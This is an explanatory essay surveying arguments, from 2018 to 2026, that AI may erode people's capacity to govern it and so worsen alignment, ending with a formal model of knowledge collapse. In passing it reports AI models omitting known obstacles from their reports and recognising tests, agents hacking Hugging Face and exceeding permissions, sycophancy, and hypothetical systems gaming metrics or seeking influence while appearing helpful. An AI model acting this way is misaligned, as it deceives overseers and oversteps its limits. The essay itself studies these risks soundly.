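# Whether people can lose the ability to govern AI well, and what that would do to alignment

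## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

AI governance means deciding, through laws, company rules, tests and public debate, how companies may build artificial intelligence and how people may use it. It takes voters, legislators, officials, scientists and AI testing staff who can judge the technology. Over roughly the past eight years, some writers have argued that this ability can decline, partly through the use of AI itself, and that a decline would make AI systems less likely to do what people intend. These are separate claims, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.

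### Who has to judge what

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was unhappy with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Several groups of people have a part in deciding whether to release a model, and each has something different to judge.

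The developer's staff must decide whether the test results are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the board may oversee it. The results can be hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's test report, in which the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give good behaviour in a test. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are also debating whether some unreleased models should ever reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem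 lançadas* (2026).

Outside testers have to judge whether the developer's tests could have caught the failures that matter. The US government has a centre for this, CAISSI, in its Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

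Regulators judge whether a company has met the law. California's officials are working out how to apply the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the officials' choices to matter well beyond the state.

Legislators judge what the law should be. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November 2026. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. The president's order of 2 June provides only for voluntary access. The bill would also let a developer release the model if the government missed its deadline, so a legislator choosing between the bill and the order needs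 a view on whether the agency could finish in time, but need not know how to train a model.

Voters choose legislators and decide how much weight to give AI relative to other issues. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the voter backlash in that autumn's congressional elections. Voters need less technical detail than the other groups discussed here, but they have to work out whom to believe.

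### Governance capacity and its parts

Governance capacity is the ability of the public, its representatives, officials and experts to understand AI well enough to make decisions about it, and to correct decisions that prove wrong.

One is information. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside scientists, however clever, cannot assess a testing scheme without reading it.

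Skill is the ability to weigh the information officials receive. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives the example of a physician, who doesn't need to do every calculation by hand but must notice when a number is clinically implausible. Similarly, an official must notice when a test could not have detected the failure it was meant to rule out.

People who have all the skills needed to oversee AI can still fail at it if they stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests from an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own) stop looking closely at what they approve.

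Nobody can check everything, so judging AI well also depends largely on trusting sound sources. For example, a developer may offer a safety case, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A legislator who believes every safety case, or none, judges badly, because trust helps to the extent that it matches how reliable the source is.

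Finally, institutions have to turn judgement into decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's distinction between two conditions of accountability. A body that holds someone to account must be able to understand what they did, and must have the power to impose consequences. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that in companies, a human signature gives little assurance if the signatory has no access to the reasons for a decision and no effective control over it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists ways AI could damage institutions even if every individual judged as well as before. For example, decision-making could become more opaque, authority could become concentrated in the companies that provide the models, and institutions could interpret what the public wants less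 accurately.

A surplus of one part rarely makes up for the lack of another, so averaging them would be a mistake. Looking only at the best-informed people would also be a mistake. Yao argues that capacity has to be spread across affected people, intermediaries such as caseworkers and engineers, and public or professional communities. He compares this with elections, where citizens can delegate lawmaking but have a democracy in name only if they lose all ability to criticise or replace their representatives. If a country had fifty excellent experts in one agency and nobody outside could argue with them, it would be poorly placed to find out when they were wrong.

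Capacity also doesn't depend on reaching any particular conclusion. A government might understand AI well and still let developers race ahead because it cares more about growth or staying ahead of China. Disagreeing with that decision is not a reason to think the government was unable to judge.

Oversight means checking what AI systems and their developers do, with the power to stop or change it. It ranges from a user approving an agent's next step to a regulator ordering a model off the market. Governance capacity is what people need to do this well.

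### Decline, shortfall, or a low level all along

"People can't govern AI" can mean at least three things. One is an absolute decline, in which people judge worse than they used to on questions of the same difficulty. For example, a legislature's technical staff might find the flaw in seven out of ten faulty test reports in 2020, but in only five out of ten new, equally difficult ones in 2026.

Now suppose they still find seven in reports of the old kind, but only four in reports about the agents of 2026. This is a relative shortfall, in which people judge as well as before but the questions have become harder or come faster. Alternatively, these staff might have found only four in any year, whatever the reports were about. In that case the baseline was always low and nothing has declined.

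A single survey in which most legislators fail a quiz about AI is consistent with all of these. One measurement against a fixed standard can show that the level is low today, but showing that it has fallen requires a comparison over time that holds difficulty constant. An experiment that tests the same people before and after a month of using AI makes that comparison over a short period. Comparing heavy users with non-users on a single day gives weaker evidence, since people who already judge poorly may be the ones who use AI heavily.

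Evidence of a relative shortfall has to cover changes in what governing AI demands as well as changes in people's abilities. Nearly two months passed between OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor, and the review in the congressional bill could take 60 days. By that crude measure, government reviewers would finish with one version at about the time the next was ready, even if no one's judgment had worsened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly links the strain on oversight to a growing gap in capability. Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers have to make decisions about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks.

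If people are losing a skill through lack of practice (deskilling), more practice might restore it. More practice would help much less if their skills are intact but they get thirty days for a job that needs ninety.

### Alignment, and with whom

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers, users and society intend, including in situations nobody checked. Most of the difficulty is in those unchecked situations. Developers train a modern model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model produces answers or actions, some method scores them, and training adjusts the model so that it scores higher. In human feedback training, human judges provide the scores. If the scoring leaves out something the developers care about, a model can score well and still behave badly. No set of tests covers everything the model will meet after release.

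Bengio and colleagues allow the intentions that count in alignment to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes the distinction that matters most here, between direct and social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everybody it affects.

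They give two examples. A developer who wants to avoid racial bias leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants, but the program uses names, addresses and schools as stand-ins and ends up biased anyway. It is directly misaligned, because it doesn't do what its developer wants. Another developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, political polarisation rises steeply, and he carries on regardless. This system does what its developer wants but is socially misaligned. The first developer has his own reasons to fix the problem, while the second probably needs outside pressure. So one would expect a loss of governance capacity to damage social alignment more than direct alignment.

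Social alignment is hard to define, though. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that harm is not proof of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He wants the target fixed in advance, since otherwise people can call any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards. He also worries that AI systems may change the values by which people later assess them. If he is right, a system could seem better aligned because people's values had shifted to fit it, even while their judgement was getting worse.

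One reply, from Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to settle on a single set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. This approach also makes alignment depend on governance capacity from the start, since a fair process needs people who can take part in it.

### The chain, and what would break it

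Put together, the claim runs as follows.

1. Something weakens people's judgement about AI.
2. Weaker judgement leads to worse decisions about AI.
3. Worse decisions lead to worse-aligned AI systems.
4. Those systems weaken judgement further.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks* ("epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge, evidence and the forming of beliefs), suggest that AI might weaken people's judgement through persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. They also think AI could improve how people reason, though not by default. The claim that AI weakens judgement would be wrong if people who used AI heavily for years still judged questions of the same difficulty as well as before. It would matter much less if the losses faded as people adapted,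 as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which is more demanding. That is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

If judgement was always poor, this link fails, but the next two may still hold, because poor judgement can lead to poor decisions even if it never declined.

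Testing whether weaker judgement leads to worse decisions requires a definition of "worse" that does not depend on luck. Großmann's analogy with negligence law also applies here, so a decision should be assessed by what people could have known at the time. Weaker judgement might not lead to worse decisions if stronger forces determined the outcome anyway, or if a few sound institutions made up for weak judgement elsewhere. Wiblin notes that an AI law needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override a presidential veto. He also thinks AI policy differs greatly from what voters say they want. If he is right, somewhat better or worse judgement among voters may change little, at least for now.

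Governance decisions can affect AI systems themselves, for instance by changing what developers must test. But perhaps developers would align their models equally well whatever governments did. The GPT-6.1 Astra case gives this some support, because OpenAI held the model back even though the federal testing scheme was voluntary. I wouldn't rely on it, though, because it shows only how one company behaved in a year of intense scrutiny.

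The link would also fail if alignment is so hard that good decisions make no difference. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended uses, but he still wants political and institutional measures alongside the technical ones, so he does not go that far.

More harm from AI isn't enough to establish this link either. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments without live internet access. A bad decision to loosen the sandbox would make the model more dangerous without changing its alignment.

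AI systems weaken people's judgement further only if they are misaligned in a particular way. Sycophancy, the tendency of a system to tell users what they want to hear, could plausibly do this, whereas an agent that oversteps its permissions on a company's network does not obviously make anyone a worse judge. Mitchell and colleagues describe how poor judgement and misalignment might reinforce each other: a tired overseer approves plans quickly, the developer counts the approvals as success in training, and the system comes to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that get even less scrutiny. The claim that misalignment weakens judgement would be false if users of worse-aligned systems judged no worse than users of better-aligned ones. Although failures that nobody notices do not prompt any correction, visible ones might even improve judgement by making people more alert. OpenAI, for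 example, strengthened its safeguards after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

A feedback loop can exist without the losses growing indefinitely. If each unit of lost judgement causes a further loss of 0.2 units, the total approaches 1.25 units (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on). The total grows without limit only if each loss causes another at least as large.

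No one kind of evidence covers the whole chain:

| Kind of evidence | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and formal models | Whether the links fit together, and under which assumptions a decline feeds on itself | Whether those assumptions are true |
| Experiments on whether AI changes beliefs | Whether something weakens judgement | Whether the new beliefs are worse, and whether they last |
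| Experiments on judging with AI help, and after its removal | Whether something weakens judgement; over short spans, absolute decline | Effects over years and outside the laboratory |
| Surveys, usage records and audits | How common the suspected causes are; the baseline; decline, where the same questions recur | What caused any change |
| Case records of governments | Whether weaker judgement leads to worse decisions | Whether officials were unable to judge or chose otherwise |
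| Experiments on people who judge AI outputs | Whether weaker judges produce worse training signals, and whether systems exploit them | Whether developers' other checks catch the errors |
| Records of how decisions change what developers do | Whether worse decisions lead to worse-aligned systems | What developers would have done anyway |

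## How the argument has been made, 2018 to 2026

Few writers have argued both that AI could weaken people's judgement and that weaker judgement would produce worse-aligned AI. Most have written mainly about the first claim. They also differ on whether people's judgement would get worse or would only fall behind as AI advances.

### Early versions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on AI safety for many years, set out one version in 2018. He began with two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems: they can behave badly in situations unlike anything in their training data, and someone who searches for an input that will fool them can often find one. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses, since people also form their values in a narrow range of circumstances.

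If he is right, an AI system could damage people's judgement while trying to help them. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. It might invent entertainments they can't resist. It might answer a moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation would be worse, because an AI system can easily check whether a target has changed his mind, and so can learn the skill by practice. Anyone defending against it has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that.

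Other researchers objected that people can reason explicitly as well as react intuitively, and that they have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But he pointed out that they sometimes fail in the same direction, and cited cults and Nazism as cases of people exploiting this weakness in one another. These examples are strong evidence that the weakness exists, but they don't show how easily an AI system could exploit it.

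In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, maths and science. If it does, AI will put people in new situations faster than it helps them think about those situations. Dai supplies the first link in the chain and makes the fourth easier to establish. A system that does exactly what its user wants could still make the user a worse judge.

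Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, credits Dai with sharpening one of the examples in *What failure looks like* (2019), the difference between persuading someone and helping him work out what is true. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour goals that are easy to measure over goals that matter more.

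Companies, police forces and legislatures would then pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. For a while people would notice the problems and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this work would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would automate it too, and the systems doing it would also pursue something measurable. People might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them would be getting richer.

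Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, consider a police force whose AI systems learn to minimise reported crime. At first, crime falls. The force spends less on training human officers, and soon it can't afford to go back. Later the systems learn that suppressing complaints also lowers the figure. Clarke and Whittlestone note that predictive policing software already has a smaller version of this problem.

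Christiano gives the fullest early account of the fourth link because he starts with systems that pursue the wrong goal. In his story, human reasoning falls behind AI systems that keep improving, but it doesn't get worse in absolute terms. Clarke and Whittlestone's police force also declines in absolute terms, because it stops training people.

Christiano also gives a reason for the third link, from poor decisions to worse-aligned systems. He worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence while appearing helpful. People can remove such systems only as long as they can outthink them. But he adds that a society that handles small failures well may never have a medium-sized failure to serve as a warning about large ones.

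These two writers were mostly concerned with how people reason. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote about "epistemic security", roughly the protection of the processes through which a society gets and checks its information. Two years later Clarke and Whittlestone looked at how AI could both help and harm those processes. AI was already helping to predict the spread of Zika and Covid-19, and research assistants built on language models might help people make progress on hard problems, including AI alignment. Here the chain runs in reverse, because AI improves people's judgement, which then helps them improve AI.

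Clarke and Whittlestone also expected persuasion tools to do harm even if nobody misused them. If many groups used them to spread many different ideas, people might split into communities that hardly talk to each other. People who knew this was happening might then trust every source less, including the good ones. Clarke and Whittlestone think too little trust in public health advice probably caused much of the reluctance to take vaccines and wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is a plausible example of people losing trust in good sources, but AI was not the main cause of the mistrust.

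They also discuss the "pacing problem", the difficulty governments have in keeping up with technology. Developers know more than regulators and can pay higher salaries. Companies lobby to keep rules that suit them. Officials have to foresee a technology's effects before those effects become hard to change, when officials know least about them. Faster science would make these problems worse, even if officials' judgment stayed as good as it is now.

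### Losing influence without losing judgement

The most influential recent version of the argument does not depend on people's judgement getting worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and pass on the ideas. They think most people underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people for these things.

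If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Its citizens could still vote and understand what was happening, but they would have lost much of their bargaining power. This process, called gradual disempowerment, can lead to bad decisions even when people's judgement is sound.

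Other parts of the argument do concern judgement. Societies slowly learned to recognise spam, propaganda bots and addictive feeds, but AI could produce new versions faster than people learn to resist them. A committee can question a human official, but an AI system's decisions may be too complex for anyone to review without more AI. In both cases, people's judgement could fall short of what is needed without getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how skills could themselves decline, because firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which may be well before AI can do so.

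Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because many of the obvious remedies move it somewhere else. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, people keep their incomes but the state gains leverage over them. If the state regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what citizens know. Giving citizens more control over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whatever is shaping citizens' opinions. More democracy is still a partial remedy, but how much it helps depends on how well voters can judge.

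Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for societies as well as AI systems. They think a society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system in it followed its instructions. Their argument is therefore about the alignment of societies, and it gives little reason to expect AI systems to start disobeying their operators.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this family of scenarios and identifies an assumption they share, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The two may not happen together, because AI currently depends on skilled people to build it, repair it and notice its faults. If those people lost their skills first, progress might slow and give everyone else time to react. The scenarios are therefore most plausible if AI can take over its own upkeep before human expertise declines.

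### Where institutions might fail

Kulveit and colleagues describe a long-run direction. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues look for the specific places where institutions would fail. They treat government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns what was decided and why, which shapes what people send in next.

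One of their examples is a government agency that asks for public comments and checks that every commenter is a real person. Officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once anyone can get such a letter from an AI system, officials can no longer infer much from it. The agency can then misread public opinion even though a real person sent every letter.

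They name seven failure modes and sort them by how they relate to alignment.

| Failure mode | How it would happen | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ways of framing a problem | Caused by alignment methods |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember their users and try to please them harden the users' existing views | Caused by alignment methods |
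| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Independent of alignment |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to make than to check | Independent of alignment |
| Unauditable authority | AI systems make huge numbers of decisions, and nobody can reliably establish the reasons for them | Worsened by alignment's limits |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI systems import the developer's values with them | Caused by alignment methods |
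| Power concentration | Institutions come to need citizens less and AI suppliers more | Independent of alignment |

Better alignment could help with some of these problems more than others. A perfectly aligned model would still make it easy to swamp an agency with comments. Alignment research could help with unauditable authority if it led to models that accurately explained their reasoning, though the number of decisions and companies' trade secrets would still hinder audits. Where alignment methods cause the problem, developers face a trade-off. Training a model to give safe, helpful answers also narrows the range of ideas it expresses, and widening that range may make the model less safe or consistent. Normative centralisation can happen even when a model behaves exactly as its developer intended.

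Homogenisation and reinforcement seem to have opposite effects, since one makes people more alike and the other drives them apart. Piedrahita and colleagues reply that people's language and framing could converge while their underlying beliefs diverged. That's possible, but researchers would have to measure the two separately. Otherwise any change in the diversity of opinion, up or down, could count as confirmation.

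Piedrahita and colleagues are also more explicit than most about the third link. They argue that alignment needs institutions that can decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If AI weakens those institutions, developers may aim at the wrong target, or miss the right one without anyone making them correct it. This is a good argument, but like that of Kulveit and colleagues, it applies mainly to social alignment, since developers have their own commercial reasons to build systems that do what customers ask.

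### Three mechanisms and a warning

Yang and 29 co-authors, including Seger, published the broadest statement of the argument in June 2026. They group the evidence under three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. Persuasion and manipulation includes deliberate uses, such as radicalisation, and accidental harm from sycophancy. Cognitive offloading is much older than AI, but they think AI makes possible a qualitatively different kind that risks cognitive decline. The feedback loops run between people and AI, and between AI systems.

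*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a simple loop in which an AI system reports some news and other AI systems take it in and spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give a real example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company, Meta. The harm was small, but the example shows that a pattern can spread from one model to the public and then into other models.

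Yang and colleagues think the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. Someone who has stopped reading original sources will find it harder to spot a misleading summary, and if he repeats it online, it may end up in the next model's training data.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "epistemic erosion" for the growing difficulty of telling truth from falsehood as AI-generated content spreads, and "enfeeblement" for people's dependence on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Trustworthy sources would help with epistemic erosion, but they might make enfeeblement worse by giving people less reason to think for themselves. To overcome enfeeblement, people would probably need to practice doing that mental work.

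Yang and colleagues end by warning that it may be critical to act before the capacity to deal with these risks erodes. They reason that repairing people's judgement takes judgement, so a society that waits may lose the means to respond. Piedrahita and colleagues use the same reasoning against the view that societies will adapt to AI without much planning, as they did to the printing press and the internet, which they associate with the economist Friedrich Hayek. They reply that societies may have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI could damage the political organisation through which societies adapt.

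If people are likely to lose the ability to govern AI well, and the loss would be hard to reverse, that is a reason to act early. If they could recover their judgement once they noticed the problem, waiting would do less harm and would let them act on better evidence. Piedrahita and colleagues present the self-reinforcing decline as conditional, which seems right because little is known about how reversible it is.

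### The case that AI will help

The optimists start from the fact that knowledge has always been hard to get. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that AI spreads it easily and fairly equally, and so strengthens whoever used to know less: patients and other laypeople dealing with experts, consumers dealing with firms, and citizens dealing with politicians. A voter could ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a politician's claim, and whether the politician used to say the opposite. Politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. The philosopher Dan Williams also expects AI to spread knowledge and strengthen citizens.

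Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better informed and better at telling true from false. An ordinary internet search produced about the same gains. The experiment is evidence against the idea that AI leaves people misinformed, but it also suggests that AI was not much better than the search tools they already had. His other example is a project that activists in Brazil launched in 2016 to examine the expenses of members of parliament. Its software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims for the public to look at.

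Page disagrees with Piedrahita and colleagues about how much effort it takes to check a claim compared with making one, which researchers could measure. Piedrahita and colleagues think AI makes plausible content easy to produce while careful checking stays slow. Page thinks AI makes checking easy too. Both could be right about different claims. Software can check expenses against rules because the receipts exist and the rules are fairly clear. It is much harder to check whether a developer's safety test would have caught a dangerous model, because the details are often private and experts may not agree on what a good test is. Much of AI governance is closer to the second case, so Page's argument probably applies less strongly there than to politics in general.

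He also attaches the conditions that AI agents serve the individual who uses them, and that competition and transparency stop AI companies from slanting what people learn. Normative centralisation is roughly what happens when those conditions fail. Page has a bad scenario of his own, AI surveillance. Near the end of the East German regime, the Stasi, its secret police, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants watching 16 million people. AI could do that work at a fraction of the cost. People under such surveillance might still think clearly, but they couldn't safely discuss what they thought, and without that discussion the public is unlikely to correct its government's mistakes.

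William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider a much more extreme case, in which AI packs a century of progress into about ten years. They expect AI to improve decision-making overall, though they take seriously the dangers of super-persuasive AI, fast-spreading ideologies and people ignoring important new discoveries. AI could check facts and arguments, build up a public record of accurate forecasts, and help people reflect. They also expect users to prefer honest models, which would give developers a reason to build them.

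One critic replied that these remedies need a stability that such a decade wouldn't have. Fact-checking on social media works because people who disagree about the facts mostly agree about what counts as evidence, and a forecaster needs time to earn trust. The point about time is strong. An AI system could quickly build a record on questions that are resolved within weeks, but that would be weak evidence of its reliability on unprecedented ones. The critic is less convincing about the prospect of AI overturning basic ideas about causality or logic, since people could make most decisions about AI without settling those.

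The critic also doubts that users will choose honesty, because on social media they often choose content that confirms what they already believe. Their choice matters to nearly everyone in this debate. The predictions of Page and of MacAskill and Moorhouse look reasonable if users reward AI systems for informing them, but if users reward systems for pleasing them, Christiano's gap between persuading and helping appears even in a competitive market. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic. Piedrahita and colleagues take this to show that developers can partly correct sycophancy, but that the training incentives behind it remain.

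Other researchers think fears about misinformation are exaggerated. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued this about AI in particular. They say that extra false content does harm only if it reaches people and displaces something better, and that most people consume little political content of any kind. Earlier research gives this view some support. Piedrahita and colleagues accept that fears about "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only what they agree with, were overstated, and that people are more politically segregated in their face-to-face networks than online. Clarke and Whittlestone had relied partly on the fear of filter bubbles in 2022. Bengio and colleagues also find limited evidence about how large AI's manipulative effects will be.

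Piedrahita and colleagues reply that a chatbot is more like a persuasive acquaintance than a broadcaster, because it answers back and addresses a person's particular doubts. That is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on older media research. Even if Simon and Altay are right, they have answered only the part of the argument about false content. People could still lose skills by handing work to AI, or lose bargaining power as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

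### What has been observed and what is inferred

Piedrahita and colleagues say all seven failure modes are already visible to some degree. The evidence is stronger for the early stages of these processes than for their effects on government. Researchers have found, for example, that language models express a narrower range of ideas than human writers do. That finding alone does not show that public debate has narrowed, that voters or officials have made worse decisions as a result, or that AI systems are less well aligned because of it.

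Some of their cases don't depend on modern AI. Without advanced AI tools, activists sent so many public records requests after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. A fake video of President Zelenskyy calling for surrender appeared in March 2022, before general-purpose AI tools were widespread, and was quickly exposed. In January 2024, a faked recording of President Biden's voice reached about 25,000 New Hampshire voters, and several states joined the investigation. These cases show that deception and overload can take less effort to cause than to deal with, but not that institutions failed to deal with them.

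Any theory of decline has to account for one of their examples, in which the public used AI to govern AI. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, the government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year, though other things may have contributed to the fall.

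Evidence about gradual harm to individuals is also thin. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes most earlier work on AI and lost skills as correlational, and reports controlled experiments that help supply the missing causal evidence. Such experiments can test for harm to individuals, but nobody can run a similar experiment on a whole political system. The claim that many small losses add up to a loss of governance capacity therefore rests for now mainly on reasoning, some of it mathematical.

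The third link has the least direct support. Christiano, writing about outthinking AI systems, and Piedrahita and colleagues, writing about institutions, both argue from how correction works. Yang and colleagues suggest only that humanity's ability to handle AI risks "may depend" on how resilient its institutions are.

### Was there a better past?

Words such as "erosion" and "decline" suggest that people used to judge well. Kulveit and colleagues state as a premise that present societies are "fairly aligned" with what people want. In a footnote they claim only "some degree of alignment", and add that we lack outside reference points for measuring it in many societal systems. Critics have asked how they know the starting point is healthy. The weaker claim is probably enough for their argument, since a government that responds only a little to its citizens can still come to respond less. But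 it makes the scale of the loss harder to judge.

Critics can point to similar problems that predate AI, some of which the argument's proponents acknowledge. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry influenced public opinion and policy for decades. Piedrahita and colleagues accept that public consultations have long favoured organised and wealthy groups, and that human officials can be opaque too. Christiano thinks people could reasonably argue about whether AI systems' purposes would be much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

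Some of the decline may also predate AI. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots were not in wide use for most of that period. Literacy is not the same as the ability to judge AI policy, but the figures are a reason not to blame AI for every fall in a measure of public reasoning.

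The versions of the argument differ in whether they assume that people once governed technology well. Deskilling requires people to have had the skill. Dai's version doesn't require past competence because, in his account, human values always had weak points that ordinary life seldom exposed. The pacing problem requires only that technology change faster than regulators can respond. A society that had never governed technology well could face both of the last two problems.

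From a low starting point, people would have less to lose, and AI help of the kind Page describes might benefit them more. But people who already find public questions confusing may hand them to AI sooner and check the answers less. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect this, and think weak institutions would make people dependent on AI faster. To test that, researchers would need to compare how people with stronger and weaker judgement use the same AI systems over time.

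## Formal models in which the capacity to judge runs down

A formal model is a set of assumptions written as equations, so that their consequences can be worked out. It might show that people would lose the ability to judge if they cut their effort sharply whenever AI gave them good advice, but it can't show that they do. So none of these models is evidence that judgement is declining. They are useful because the verbal arguments leave it unclear when a small loss would cause further losses and when it would level off, and with equations people can work out an answer that others can check.

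### Knowledge nobody is paid to maintain

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish two kinds of knowledge that go into a good decision. General knowledge helps everybody who faces a similar problem, while context-specific knowledge is about one person's case. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. Similarly, an official assessing a developer's safety test needs to know how such tests can fail and what this developer actually did.

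The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who has noted a patient's symptoms still can't treat her without understanding the disease. The model also assumes that the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system working again, and if she posts the solution online, she helps everyone who meets the bug later. But she gets almost nothing for posting it. People therefore work to solve their own problems, and shared general knowledge builds up as a by-product that nobody is paid to maintain.

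It does need maintaining, because the world changes. If X is how precisely people know the general facts, the stock they pass on is given by

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + λ × I × e) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the size of the group that pools its findings, and λ is how much a unit of effort teaches other people. Together they add to the stock. Σ² is the uncertainty that changes such as new diseases or new financial products bring each period, and it reduces the stock.

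In the model, AI advises people on their individual cases. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge. Once it has told someone most of what she wanted to know about her case, she gains less from further effort of her own, so she sensibly makes less. The equations imply that, if general knowledge stays the same, she still knows more about her case than she did without AI, despite making less effort.

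But everyone else is making less effort too, so the next generation inherits less general knowledge. That makes knowledge of particular cases less useful, which gives people even less reason to make an effort. Although each person chooses well given what she inherited, later generations can end up worse off than if the AI had been less accurate.

### When the loss becomes a collapse

Whether shared knowledge levels off or vanishes depends mainly on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards, which economists express as an elasticity. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 4%. In this model, 4 is also the threshold that determines whether the stock of knowledge recovers from a very low level.

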